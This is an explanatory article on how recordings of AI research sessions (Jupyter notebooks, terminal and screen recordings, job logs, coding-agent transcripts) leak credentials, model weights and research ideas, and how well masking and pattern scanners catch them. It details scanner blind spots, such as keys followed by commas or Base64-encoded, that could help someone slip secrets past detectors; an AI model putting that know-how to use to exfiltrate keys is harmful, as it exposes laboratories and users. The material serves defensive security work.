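# How recordings of AI research sessions can leak credentials, model weights and research secrets

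## What gets recorded in a research session, and why the copy is a risk

A session recording is a stored copy of what a person or an AI agent did during one continuous period of work on a computer. Security teams at AI companies set up some recordings on purpose, while others accumulate because ordinary research software saves its own history. A recording can hold anything that appeared during the session, and in an AI laboratory that includes material the company guards closely. The recording is kept in a recording store, which may be a folder on a laptop, a cloud storage bucket or a database. People without access to the original system may be able to open that store.

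Four kinds of content matter most. Credentials are the passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys that grant access to a system. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a checkpoint is a file of the weights saved at one point in training. Anyone with all the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Outputs of unreleased models reveal what a company's next product can do. Research ideas include ways to build and train better models, as well as failed experiments that a rival would otherwise have to repeat. They also include a model's design, even in a short printout. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, but told employees to withhold "model architectures" because of the risk of leaks.

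### One session and the copies it leaves

Suppose a researcher opens a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with the results of running it, on a company server. She loads a checkpoint of an unreleased model, prints its configuration to check the number of layers, samples a few answers from it and closes her laptop. Depending on how the company has set up its machines, these copies remain:

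- The notebook file holds the configuration and the sampled answers, directly below the code that produced them. She need not have pressed save. The code change that brought autosaving to Jupyter, preserved as RhodeCode's *Merge pull request #3158 from minrk/autosave*, set a default interval of two minutes.
- A hidden folder called `.ipynb_checkpoints` holds a second copy of the notebook from the last time she did save by hand. (Jupyter calls this copy a checkpoint too. It has nothing to do with model checkpoints.)
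- A database file, `history.sqlite`, holds the code she ran. IPython, the program that runs the Python code behind most Jupyter notebooks, writes it there and keeps it from one session to the next.
- If she reached the server through a gateway that records terminals, a terminal recording exists as well. Jupyter by default prints a web address containing an access token when its server starts, so that recording may contain a credential from its first seconds.
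- If the company records desktops, there is a video of her screen.
- The notebook server and the cluster's job scheduler have each written log files, and a collector may have forwarded them to a log store, a system that gathers text records from running software so that engineers can search them.
- If she asked a coding agent for help with the sampling code, a transcript of that exchange is on disk, and the company that runs the agent's model may hold another.
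- Backups may contain any of the above.

### What each kind of record captures and misses

A notebook file is a single document in JSON, a plain-text format of nested labels and values. Jupyter's *The Notebook file format* specifies that each code cell has a `source` field for the code and an `outputs` list for what the code produced: printed text, images encoded as text, returned values, and error messages with their full traces. Collapsing or hiding an output changes a true-or-false flag in the cell's metadata but leaves the output in the file, so a colleague who is sent the notebook also receives any long printout the researcher collapsed.

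The notebook file doesn't record values that the code held in memory but didn't display, and rerunning a cell replaces its earlier output. IPython's history database fills part of that gap by storing typed input, though by default it doesn't store outputs. If someone pastes an API key into a cell, runs it and then deletes the cell, the next save removes the key from the notebook, but it remains in `history.sqlite`.

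Terminal recordings capture the text that programs send to the screen. Teleport, a company whose access gateway records server sessions, saves all of this text to document what the user saw. Anyone who replays the recording can read a displayed file in full, even if it scrolled past the user in half a second. But if the user runs a script from disk, the recording may show only the script's name and printed results.

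Passwords typed at a prompt usually do not appear on screen, so a session recorder captures them only if it records input as well as output. In a small test, Sudo (2022), the project behind a Unix program that runs commands with administrator rights, recorded both while changing a user's password. The replay showed only the prompts, but the separate file of typed input contained the new password twice, in readable text. The program can now replace such input with stars when it detects a password prompt.

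Screen video captures things that text recorders miss, such as the chat window beside the terminal, a slide with next quarter's training plan or a plot of a loss curve. Video is harder to search than text, at least until someone runs text-recognition software over the frames. If keystrokes are logged alongside the video, the recording will also contain typed passwords, even when the login box shows them as dots. Teleport's desktop recorder records the screen and mouse but not keystrokes, so it leaves those hidden passwords out.

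Unlike all of these, server and job logs can be recorded with nobody present. A training job typically prints its settings when it starts, then its progress every few steps for days or weeks, then an error trace if it crashes. Logs therefore cover long stretches of research that notebooks and screen recorders miss. They contain only what programmers chose to print and whatever error messages include. If a database connection fails, the error message can include the database's address, password included.

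Agent transcripts are the newest kind of recording and probably the most complete. An AI agent here means a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Its transcript stores the instructions, the agent's messages, the commands and often their results. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that file contents, command output and pasted text are all saved in an unencrypted transcript on disk, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. If the agent reads a `.env` file, where developers commonly keep keys, the keys go into the transcript too. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, describes how a credential that a package prints enters the text the model reads, and existing detectors for secrets in source code do not cover that channel.

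Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched every agent transcript on one developer's workstation, which held 102,233 records from 45 sessions of real work with VS Code Copilot between April and October 2026. They found credential-like strings in 1,326 records across 16 sessions. Of those records, 44 were human prompts, 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were arguments it passed to tools. Only 208 of the matches were high-confidence, and these came from just five distinct tokens, or about forty copies of each, because the agent kept repeating secrets it had picked up. The study covers one developer using one product for chip testing rather than AI research, and the count of 1,326 relies on patterns that may also match harmless strings, so the rate will not carry over to an AI laboratory. The repetition is the more useful finding, because it means that deleting the one message in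 which somebody pasted a key can leave dozens of copies behind.

A transcript does not include what people do outside the agent. For example, Khan and Kumar K S could not see any test the developer ran by hand.

The table sets out what can end up in each kind of record by accident. It does not indicate how often.

| Record | Credentials | Weights | Outputs of unreleased models | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
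| Notebook file | Keys in code, printed text and error traces | Values the researcher prints or plots | Every sample still displayed in a cell | Code, notes, configurations, plots |
| Terminal recording | Keys printed to the screen; typed passwords if it includes input | Printed values | Samples printed in the terminal | Commands, settings, progress figures |
| Screen video, with or without keystrokes | Keys in view; typed passwords if it includes keystrokes | Values in view, as pixels | Samples in view | Anything in an open window, including chats and documents |
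| Server and job logs | Keys in settings and error messages | Usually summary statistics only | Samples that the software logs during training or testing | Training settings, results and failures over a whole run |
| Agent transcript | Keys in prompts, messages, commands and results | Values that a command prints | Samples the agent requests or reads | Instructions, reasoning, files read, results |

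### Why laboratories record

Theft is the most pressing reason to keep such records. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, covers two insider cases from that year. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee arrested on charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up which officials would meet Saudi ministers. Investigators can hardly establish this without a record of what he asked the tool, and knowing that such records exist may deter other staff.

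Sessions are also recorded for more mundane reasons. Okta's *Session recording*, documentation for a product that records remote connections, lists audit, training and server monitoring. Researchers keep notebooks because the saved output is their evidence of what an experiment did, and engineers keep logs because an unattended crash leaves nothing else to work from. Someone who wants to find out afterwards what an agent did, or whether it did the work at all, needs the transcript. Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4 per cent of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95 per cent interval 17.1 to 35.7).

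Recordings are also training data. Meta collected its employees' keystrokes and clicks to teach models how people use computers, then suspended the project when the data turned out to be accessible to the whole company, as NDTV's *Meta To Stop Tracking Mouse Movements, Keystrokes Of Employees* reported. A lab that wants to train capable agents has a reason to record more sessions and keep them longer than its security team would want.

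### When a copy adds risk

A recording of a researcher's screen adds risk only if the place where it is stored is less secure than the system it recorded, is open to more people, or keeps the data longer. A second copy does not by itself harm the laboratory, because the researcher was already allowed to use the model.

That rule needs one qualification, and a little arithmetic makes it clear. Let *p* be the chance that an outsider takes some piece of content from the source within a year, and *q* the chance that an outsider takes it from the recording store. If the two break-ins are independent, the chance of losing the content by at least one route is

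1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

and the recording has added *q*(1 − *p*). Say both chances are 1 per cent. The total is then 1.99 per cent, nearly double, even though the store is exactly as strong as the source, because the attacker now has two places to try. The added risk disappears only when a single lock protects both copies, as when they sit under the same account on the same disk. Now say the store is weaker and *q* is 10 per cent. The total is 10.9 per cent, and making the source ten times safer brings it down only to about 10.1. The percentages are invented, but the lesson for spending is real: past a certain point, further protection of the source buys almost nothing while the store stays weak.

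Real stores differ from their sources in all three ways. On protection, Okta's product signs its session logs against tampering but leaves encryption to whoever stores them, and Teleport offers encryption as an option. On readership, the November 2026 report describes a relevant case, although it involves a chat system rather than a recording. OpenAI says that it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work apart from its main code repository, with strict controls on the sensitive work. Yet in 2023 an outsider took details about its GPT-4 model, and by OpenAI's own account the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. The details had spread from a place with few readers to one with many, where the hacker found them.

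A copy of a transcript can outlast the original by years. Under Anthropic's *Data usage* policy for Claude Code, the local transcript is kept for 30 days by default, and Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial customers' data is also 30 days. But if the user reports a problem with the `/feedback` command, Anthropic receives the full conversation and keeps it for five years. A credential in an old transcript is harmless once someone has revoked it, but a description of a training method can't be revoked and stays useful to competitors until they work out the method themselves.

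All of this concerns content recorded by accident during normal work. An insider who deliberately displays secrets to get them out of a secure system through the recording is a different problem. He can already read the original secrets, and stopping him depends on limiting what leaves the system at all.

The worry about recordings is sometimes overdone, because whoever can read them could often read the source anyway. Claude Code keeps its transcripts in the same directory as the user's own login credentials, so a thief who can read one can normally read the other, and finding that login in a transcript would tell him nothing new. Similarly, if every engineer at a company can read a piece of code, a recording of someone scrolling through it exposes very little when only those engineers can view it.

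However, the objection holds in general only if three conditions are all met. The same people must be able to read the source and the recording, anyone who loses access to one must lose access to the other, and the source must keep the content for as long as the recording does. A researcher who leaves a project but can still search its session recordings breaks the second condition. Sampled outputs and passing ideas may never have had a separate source. The model's answer to a particular prompt existed only in the session, so the recording is the original. A key that a program fetched from a secure vault and printed by mistake breaks the first condition, because most of the people who can open the log had no access to the key in the vault.

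Hours of recorded terminal output used to be partly protected because no one wanted to read them. According to the people who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI's code repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers in the same way, and AI agents can now sift through that much material. Teleport already sells a feature that uses language models to summarize session recordings and stores the summaries next to them. Someone with access to both the original material and a store of recordings and summaries might well start with the summaries.

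## How credentials enter recordings, and how well filters remove them

A thief can use a stolen credential within minutes, unlike a stolen research idea, and most filters look for credentials. An API key is typically a few dozen random characters that a program sends to a service to prove it has permission. Sometimes a researcher types the key into the recorded session, and software can also print it when nobody meant to display it.

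### Five routes into a notebook

The simplest way for a credential to enter a recording is for somebody to type a key into a notebook cell, either in the code or in a comment. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, a search of public code by the cloud security company Wiz, found keys in both places. The usual advice is to keep the key in a separate `.env` file and load it into the program's environment, a set of named values that a running program can look up. The code then contains only the key's name.

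That protects the code but not the output. Jupyter displays the value of the last expression in a cell, so a researcher who ends a cell with the variable's name, perhaps to check that the key loaded, sees the key itself underneath. She doesn't need a print command. The same thing happens if she displays a whole configuration in which the key is one entry among twenty. Wiz found a developer who had loaded an Azure OpenAI key from the environment in the approved way and then printed the configuration that held it. In a notebook file the mistake looks roughly like this (the fragment is invented, and real keys are longer):

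```json
{
  "cell_type": "code",
  "execution_count": 4,
  "metadata": {},
  "source": [
    "load_dotenv()\n",
    "config = {'model': 'eval-large', 'api_key': os.environ['MODEL_API_KEY']}\n",
    "config"
  ],
  "outputs": [
    {
      "output_type": "execute_result",
      "execution_count": 4,
      "metadata": {},
      "data": {
        "text/plain": ["{'model': 'eval-large', 'api_key': 'FAKE-7d21'}"]
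      }
    }
  ]
}
```

A reviewer who read only the `source` field would find nothing wrong with it. The key is in `outputs`.

Diagnostic functions can also leak credentials, in a less obvious way. Wiz found notebooks in which functions named `show()` and `list()` had printed API keys among other details. A researcher who calls such a function to see her settings may not know that they include a key.

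Leaks through error messages are even harder to predict. A saved trace normally quotes a few lines of code around the line that failed, so if one of those lines contains a key, the trace does too. Some services accept the key in a web address, as in `?key=FAKE-7d21&next=1`, and a failed request can put the whole address into the error message. Even without a key, the failed outputs that Wiz describes reveal file paths and network details, which help an intruder navigate the system.

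If the program runs in a terminal or as a job instead, the same configuration or trace ends up in the terminal recording or job log. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI applications on model-sharing sites, found 132,853 applications on Hugging Face that use secrets and 936 that write secrets to their logs while running, or about one for every 140. In 15 other cases, an application with a developer mode switched on had leaked a login token in its logs. An attacker could use such a token to take over the developer panel and copy secrets and models. Automated builds also leak secrets through their logs. One of the 14 developers whom Krause, Klemmer and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Pushed by Accident* had lost a secret through the log files of GitHub's workflow feature.

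### What remains after the researcher deletes the key

A notebook cell stores both its code and its output, so deleting the whole cell removes both. But someone who notices a key may delete only the line that displayed the configuration, and unless they run the cell again, the old output stays in the notebook. *Characterizing Feedback Statements in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2026), which analyses public notebooks, lists this kind of mismatch between code and stored output as a threat to its own results. The key also remains if they delete the cell that loaded it but leave a later cell whose output displays it.

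Even after a researcher properly deletes a key from a notebook, it may remain in the `.ipynb_checkpoints` copy and in any backup of the autosaved file, and IPython's history keeps it if somebody typed it. If the researcher committed the notebook to Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their files, removing the key in a later commit doesn't help, because anyone with the repository can recover the earlier version, as Meli, McNiece and Reaves point out in *How Bad Can It Git*, their 2019 study of leaked keys on GitHub.

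Once a key has been in a saved file, then, the only step that deals with every copy at once is to revoke it.

### How often working keys turn up in public notebooks

Wiz's researchers spent a month scanning thousands of public repositories and found hundreds of secrets that they confirmed were valid, which excludes the placeholders and test strings that inflate other counts. Notebooks contained far more of these secrets than any other type of file. The most common keys in notebooks were for Hugging Face, followed by Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models) and Weights & Biases, a service where researchers track their training runs. Weights & Biases keys are a particular concern for a laboratory because one key may give access to the settings and results of every run the team has logged there.

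About a third of the secrets belonged to personal projects. Wiz divides the rest equally among companies, company employees, startups, open-source projects and university research. It concludes that about 40 per cent of the secrets could affect companies, which matches the combined share of the first three groups. Of that 40 per cent, 56 per cent were in employees' personal repositories, which an employer's own scanner would probably never cover.

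These figures come from Wiz, a company that sells a secret scanner. Wiz chose repositories by how active their developers were but withholds the rest of its selection method, so it is unclear what population the sample represents. Wiz also says it did not carry out a systematic study. It gives inconsistent figures for how many of the five most common secret types are related to AI, with four in the article's summary and three in the body. The file types are ranked by the number of secrets found in them, which doesn't show how likely any one notebook is to contain a key. Wiz gives examples of the routes described above but doesn't count how often each occurred.

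NVIDIA's security team ran TruffleHog, a widely used open-source scanner, over about 3.5 million notebooks and Python files that people had run on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between April 2020 and August 2023. The team found just over 140 distinct working credentials, or about one for every 25,000 files. That rate is low, but many of the files are successive versions of one another, and the scan could find only the kinds of key that TruffleHog could verify. Competition code also tends to need fewer outside services than a company's research code, since Kaggle usually supplies the data.

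*Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), an academic survey of bugs and vulnerabilities, reported no security issues in notebook documents, but it probably did not cover leaked credentials. The problems it describes are software flaws such as cross-site scripting, in which a malicious notebook runs code in the reader's browser, and a working key in a notebook's output is not that kind of flaw.

Even a low leak rate can expose thousands of secrets. Zimmermann, in *Thousands of Live Secrets Found Across Four Cloud Development Environments*, scanned 22.2 million public projects on four browser-based coding sites and found 8,792 working secrets, about one for every 2,500 projects. None of the sites had built-in secret scanning. One secret belonged to a GitHub employee and gave write access to GitHub's production source code.

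Credentials probably appear more often in a laboratory's recordings than in public code, though I know of no measurement. A recorder keeps every draft, including work that people would not have chosen to publish or might have tidied first.

### Clearing outputs

The least selective filter deletes every output when the researcher saves or commits a notebook. This blocks four of the five routes, because echoed variables, printed configurations, diagnostic listings and error traces are all stored in the `outputs` field. It also removes sampled model answers and printed weights, which a filter that searches for keys would leave in place.

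Clearing a notebook's outputs leaves any key typed into a code cell in the notebook's JSON, as a guest post on the blog of GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, points out. It also doesn't remove keys from IPython's history, a terminal recording or a video of the same session. If the clearing runs only at commit, the file on the researcher's disk still contains the outputs as well as the code.

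Clearing a notebook's saved outputs also removes the researcher's evidence. Wiz notes that Git's ignore file can exclude notebooks altogether but can't single out those with outputs. To keep the evidence, a team can share cleared copies and store the full versions where fewer people can read them.

### Masking secrets the system already knows

A company that issues credentials from a central store has a list of them. Its logging software can compare each line of output with the list before saving it and put a placeholder wherever a listed string occurs. Such exact matching works on a password with no recognisable form just as well as on a standard API key. It also raises few false alarms as long as the secrets are long. (If somebody registers `test` as a password, every "test" in the logs turns into a placeholder.)

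Any change to the string defeats this filter. Base64, a common way of rewriting data in 64 safe characters, turns `FAKE-7d21` into `RkFLRS03ZDIx`, which gets past a filter that lists only the original. Anyone who finds the encoded version can decode it in a second. Adding that version to the list only partly helps, because Base64 encodes characters in groups of three. The same key can therefore come out differently when a username and a colon precede it, as they do in one standard method of logging in to websites.

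Splitting a credential has the same effect. A program might print a key's first five characters on one line and the rest on the next. In a terminal recording that stores output as timed events, a key typed by hand can arrive one character per event, so the filter has to join the events before it compares anything.

The filter misses any credential that isn't on the list. This is a serious gap in research work, where people sign up for outside services themselves. A researcher's personal Hugging Face token, for example, may not be in her employer's secret store.

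### Pattern scanners

Scanners such as TruffleHog and Gitleaks, another open-source program, search for strings that look like keys, so they don't need a list of a company's secrets. Meli and colleagues observed that Amazon's access key IDs begin with `AKIA` and Google's API keys with `AIza`, so a short rule can describe them. For keys without a fixed form, some scanners look for strings that seem unusually random. Passwords are much harder to detect because they can be virtually any string, so Meli and colleagues left them out of their study.

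A scanner's recall is the share of real secrets it finds, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are real. If a person has to check each alert, false alarms wear them out. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks on ten popular repositories. If the scanner masks text automatically, recall matters more, because a missed key stays readable while a false alarm only blanks out a harmless string. Precision still matters, because AI research output is full of random-looking strings such as run identifiers and file checksums, and a record with all of them blanked out is not much use.

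Three studies from 2026 measured these numbers on different material:

- Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *IssueGuard*, used problem reports from GitHub, which mix prose, logs and code much as an agent transcript does. Their own tool, IssueGuard, first applies 761 patterns and then has a small language model judge each match from the surrounding text.
- Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated 400 artificial credentials of ten types.
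- *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) used 194 credentials that web applications exposed while running.

| Material | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub problem reports (Rahman and colleagues) | TruffleHog | 55% | 94% |
| | Gitleaks | 49% | 90% |
| | IssueGuard | 92% | 93% |
| 178 public repositories (Rahman and colleagues) | IssueGuard's model | 51% | 87% |
| Artificial credentials (Mishra) | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |
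| | Gitleaks | 100% | 80–90% |
| Running web applications (*Secrets That Survive Everything*) | TruffleHog | not reported | 37% |
| | SecretSifter, built for running applications | not reported | 78% |

TruffleHog's recall ranges from 37 to 94 per cent depending on what it searches. In a store with 1,000 different exposed keys, it could miss anywhere from about 60 to more than 630. None of the tests used session recordings, so a laboratory can't apply the table's figures to its own store. The high figures also come from an easier test, because Rahman and colleagues built their dataset from strings that their patterns had already matched. Secrets in unfamiliar formats were left out, so they couldn't be counted as misses.

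Mishra's experiments help explain why keys get through. She placed the same credentials in a dozen settings, such as a quoted assignment, a list or a web address, and checked whether the right rule still fired. Gitleaks version 8.21.2 found a quoted Amazon key but missed the same key as an unquoted argument to a function. For six of the nine credential types it covers, its rules require a quotation mark, a space or one of a few other characters after the key, so they always miss a key followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. This matters for recordings because printed output often drops the quotation marks that source code needs. The failed web address shown earlier, with `&next=1` straight after the key, is in the form that these rules miss.

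TruffleHog had no trouble with punctuation, but it needed context. It never detected an Amazon key ID on its own and always did once the matching secret key was in the same file. If a recording store cuts a session into separate records, one per message, the two halves could end up apart and escape. (Mishra ran TruffleHog without its option of testing keys against the live service.)

The third scanner in the comparison is Mishra's own. It missed every SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen, which is one in 64, and her first fix made it miss other SendGrid keys instead. She reports both faults and does not rank the tools, because ten credential types are too few for any of the differences in recall to be statistically significant. She confirmed the Gitleaks fault in its published rules, so readers don't have to trust a competitor on that finding. She did not test encoded keys.

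Failures like these recur on every scan, so running the same scanner twice gains nothing. Combining it with exact matching can help. Agent transcripts can hold some forty copies of one token, as in Khan and Kumar K S's study. If the scanner catches any one of them, the store's software can search for that exact string and remove the others, including copies the scanner missed because of an adjacent comma.

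Detectors that use machine learning promise better precision, and their published scores need some care. A language model in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.985. The test contained 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. Real output has far fewer secrets among the candidates, and precision depends heavily on that share. If π is the share of candidates that are real secrets, *r* the recall and *f* the fraction of harmless candidates that the detector wrongly flags, then

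precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose a detector flags 98.5 per cent of real credentials (*r* = 0.985) and 1.5 per cent of other candidates (*f* = 0.015), which fits the published score. Its precision is 98.5 per cent if half the candidates are real, but about 40 per cent if one in a hundred is. The precision of IssueGuard's model fell similarly, from 92 to 51 per cent, when Rahman and colleagues moved it from their benchmark to public repositories, although a change in the material may account for some of the fall.

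Duplicate samples also inflate the scores. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, examined SecretBench, a standard collection of 97,479 samples for training and testing secret detectors, and found that 69 per cent of the samples had at least one exact duplicate in the collection. A model can therefore be tested on samples it memorised in training. When they tested only on unique samples, the recall of their weakest model fell from 86 to 56 per cent. The strongest model's recall fell from 98 to 92 per cent, so a good model does learn patterns that apply to new samples.

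Every scanner that relies on known patterns has trouble with new key formats. Wiz lists AI services whose keys at least one popular scanner misses, including Groq, Perplexity, several Chinese model companies, and Weights & Biases, whose keys are the third most common in notebooks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81 per cent more than in 2024. It also reports that keys from newer vendors are much more likely to get past GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing keys it recognises. Both companies sell scanners, but independent evidence supports their findings. Hugging Face scans its users' code with TruffleHog, and *Your Space is My Zone* still found 2,934 different tokens in the source code of applications there. Scanners will probably miss a laboratory's internal tokens more often, because no public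 scanner has a rule for a format that only one company uses, so the laboratory has to write its own.

### Typed passwords, video and the pause button

The sudo project replaces passwords typed at a prompt with stars by recognising the prompt rather than the format of the password. It may miss input to a program that asks for a "passphrase" or "token" in unfamiliar wording, and it will miss a key that someone pastes into an ordinary command.

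Before a filter can search a video for credentials and blur them, software has to read the text in the frames. Reading errors make exact matching much less reliable. If the software reads each character correctly 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it reads a 40-character key without a mistake only 67 per cent of the time (0.99⁴⁰). A pattern scanner tolerates some errors, since mistaking a capital I for a small l still leaves a string of the right shape, but a misread prefix or a stray space in the middle can hide the key. To save computing time, the software may also check only one frame every few seconds and miss a key that scrolls past in between. Someone who steals the recording can find that key by stepping through the video frame by frame.

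Images inside notebooks raise the same difficulty, because a scanner that reads the file processes only the encoding of a plot or pasted screenshot, not the words in the picture. Images also make notebooks large, and Wiz advises companies to check whether their scanner processes large notebook files at all.

The last option is to let staff pause the recording before they handle something sensitive. Only this measure could in principle protect a research idea or a chat window as well as a key, because a person decides what is sensitive. But people often overlook secrets. Rahman and colleagues asked 50 developers, testers and managers to submit GitHub reports and told them to look for secrets first. When they checked by eye, 66 per cent still submitted a secret they had overlooked. Those participants had the text in front of them and all the time they wanted, whereas a researcher with a pause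 button has to act before the key appears, which is impossible with an unexpected error trace. A dishonest employee could also use the button to keep their actions out of the recording.

### Keeping the key out of the session

The filters described so far try to catch a key after it has appeared, but it is safer to keep it from appearing at all. Python's `getpass` function reads a key without displaying what the user types, so the key isn't in the code. But the key is then an ordinary value in memory, and a cell that ends with the variable's name will display it. Secret managers, which supply a key to a program on request, have the same weakness. The GitGuardian guest post recommends them as the best solution for notebooks, but its sample code fetches a secret from Amazon's manager and prints it. Running that code as written saves the secret in the notebook's output.

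Some keys will leak, but short-lived credentials soon stop working. A researcher's program proves its identity to an issuing service, for instance through the machine it runs on. The service returns a token that works for perhaps an hour and only for the data the program needs, and the program requests another when it expires. The tokens in a week-old recording have therefore expired, including those that every filter missed. NVIDIA recommends this approach to research teams after its Kaggle scan.

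Relying on owners to replace leaked keys has a poor record. Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, tested 10,616 Amazon keys that had surfaced publicly over the previous four years and found that 88 per cent still worked (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 2026). The median working key was five years old. Krause and colleagues cite a Toyota credential that was published on GitHub in 2017, stayed valid for more than five years and gave access to the accounts of 296,019 customers. Owners who don't replace keys that the whole internet could read are unlikely to replace one because it appeared in an internal recording that nobody has reported stolen.

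A stolen token works until it expires. Someone who can read log lines as they arrive may be able to use a one-hour token for most of that hour, and the thieves who obtained browser recordings from Okta's support system in 2023 used tokens that were still valid. The credential a program uses to request new tokens also needs protection, since anyone who copies it can keep requesting them. Tying those requests to a particular machine is better than storing another permanent key.

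The strictest design keeps the key out of the researcher's code altogether. The program sends its request to a separate service, which adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for this separation in AI agents, with a vault that holds the keys and text for the model that never contains them. An agent can't repeat a key in its transcript if it never receives the key. An outside service may still quote the key in an error message, so the separate service should mask its own keys in whatever it passes back. Exact matching works well for this because the service knows which strings to look for.

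A vault does put many keys in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets its users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. The same paper notes that users had to treat every secret as exposed, even though the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took or used all of them.

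## How much of a model's weights a recording can hold

A large model's weights take up far more space than a credential, which fits on one line of a log. A model with 70 billion weights, also called parameters, takes up 70 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, and a thief needs practically all of them to run the model. The danger a recording poses to the weights therefore depends mainly on how much data the recording holds.

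### What a printed matrix shows

A model keeps most of its weights in large matrices, and a researcher may print one to check that it loaded correctly. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, abbreviates large arrays when it prints them. According to its documentation page *torch.set_printoptions*, PyTorch's default for an array with more than 1,000 values is to show only three items at each end of each dimension, with four digits of precision.

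A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, a plausible size in a 70-billion-parameter model, has about 67 million values. The printout shows 36 of them and looks like this (the values are invented):

```
tensor([[ 0.0132, -0.0047,  0.0215,  ..., -0.0081,  0.0169,  0.0024],
        [-0.0198,  0.0073, -0.0012,  ...,  0.0140, -0.0066,  0.0231],
        [ 0.0055,  0.0187, -0.0104,  ..., -0.0029,  0.0092, -0.0175],
        ...,
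        [ 0.0211, -0.0038,  0.0126,  ...,  0.0061, -0.0143,  0.0017],
        [-0.0090,  0.0164,  0.0049,  ..., -0.0202,  0.0035,  0.0118],
        [ 0.0027, -0.0151,  0.0083,  ...,  0.0194, -0.0058, -0.0109]])
```

If the model has 560 such matrices and a script prints them all, the recording gains about 20,000 values, or one in every 3.5 million weights. Running the script again adds no new values, because PyTorch shows the same corners each time. Such scripts often print the name and size of each matrix too, which reveals most of the model's architecture in a few pages.

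PyTorch abbreviates printed arrays by default, but its "full" setting turns this off, and arrays of up to 1,000 values always appear complete. A program that converts an array to a Python list before logging it also records every value. But a full printout of that one matrix would be about 600 megabytes of text, which the researcher would almost certainly notice.

### How long the whole model would take

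A screen video can't capture text faster than the screen displays it. Suppose a full screen holds 6,000 characters and each character carries six bits, the density of the Base64 encoding described earlier. One screen then carries 6,000 × 6 / 8 = 4,500 bytes, so the whole model needs

70,000,000,000 / 4,500 ≈ 15.6 million screens.

Displaying the whole model at one new full screen per second takes 180 days without a break. Ordinary decimal numbers take up more space, at about nine characters per weight including the sign, comma and space. A screen then fits about 670 weights, and displaying the model takes more than three years.

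Terminal recordings, notebooks, logs and agent transcripts have no such speed limit, since they store text as fast as a program writes it. The size of the file would reveal an accidental leak. In decimal form, the 70 billion weights take up about 630 gigabytes of text. A recorder that stopped at one gigabyte would have saved 0.16 per cent of them.

Pictures hold more than text, so the 4,500-byte figure doesn't cover plots. If a researcher draws the same matrix as a heat map 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, each pixel represents about 67 weights, so the plot shows the matrix's broad pattern but not its individual values.

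A laboratory can therefore rule out losing a large model through an accidental printout. The calculation doesn't apply to an insider who deliberately moves weights.

### Small files that matter on their own

Some valuable research artifacts are much smaller than a model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state while it runs to shift its behaviour, for example to make it refuse fewer requests. A vector of 8,192 two-byte values takes up 16 kilobytes, or four screens.

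An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what a model does without replacing the original weights. LoRA, a common type, leaves a large matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so the model uses *W* + *AB*. If *W* is 8,192 by 8,192, *A* is 8,192 by 8 and *B* is 8 by 8,192, then *A* and *B* together have 131,072 values, about 0.2 per cent as many as *W*. The table compares these sizes, assuming two bytes per value for the vector and adapters and one byte for the rest.

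| Item | Size | Time at one dense screen a second |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 16 kB | 4 seconds |
| Adapter for one matrix | 262 kB | 1 minute |
| Adapter for two matrices in each of 80 layers | 42 MB | 2.6 hours |
| One 8,192 by 8,192 matrix | 67 MB | 4.1 hours |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 70 GB | 180 days |

Whether a leaked adapter or steering vector is useful depends on the model it belongs to. If a company has adapted an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the adapter may be the only secret part, and a thief with it can rebuild the whole product. An adapter for a secret model is useless without that model's weights, but it becomes useful if those weights leak later.

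A recording can also contain whole files. A notebook can embed a file or an array in an output, where a reader sees only a chart or a link. Plotly, a library for interactive charts, saves the plotted numbers in the notebook so that readers can zoom in. A chart of a steering vector therefore contains the vector itself. Tools for tracking training runs let researchers attach checkpoints to a run's log, and anyone who can download the attachment then has the entire model, regardless of how much a screen can show.

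A memory dump is a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program crashes, so that engineers can look for the fault. It contains whatever weights were in that memory, at full precision. Large models usually run on several processors at once, so one dump may hold only part of the model. If eight programs share a 70-gigabyte model equally, a dump from one of them could contain 8.75 gigabytes of it. An ordinary dump covers the computer's main memory, but a running model's weights are mostly in the separate memory of its graphics processors, so the dump may contain only the weights left in main memory after loading. If a laboratory also dumps graphics memory, the dump can include the weights stored there.

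Since key filters ignore all these files, their safety depends on who can open the recording store and on whether the laboratory encrypts it.

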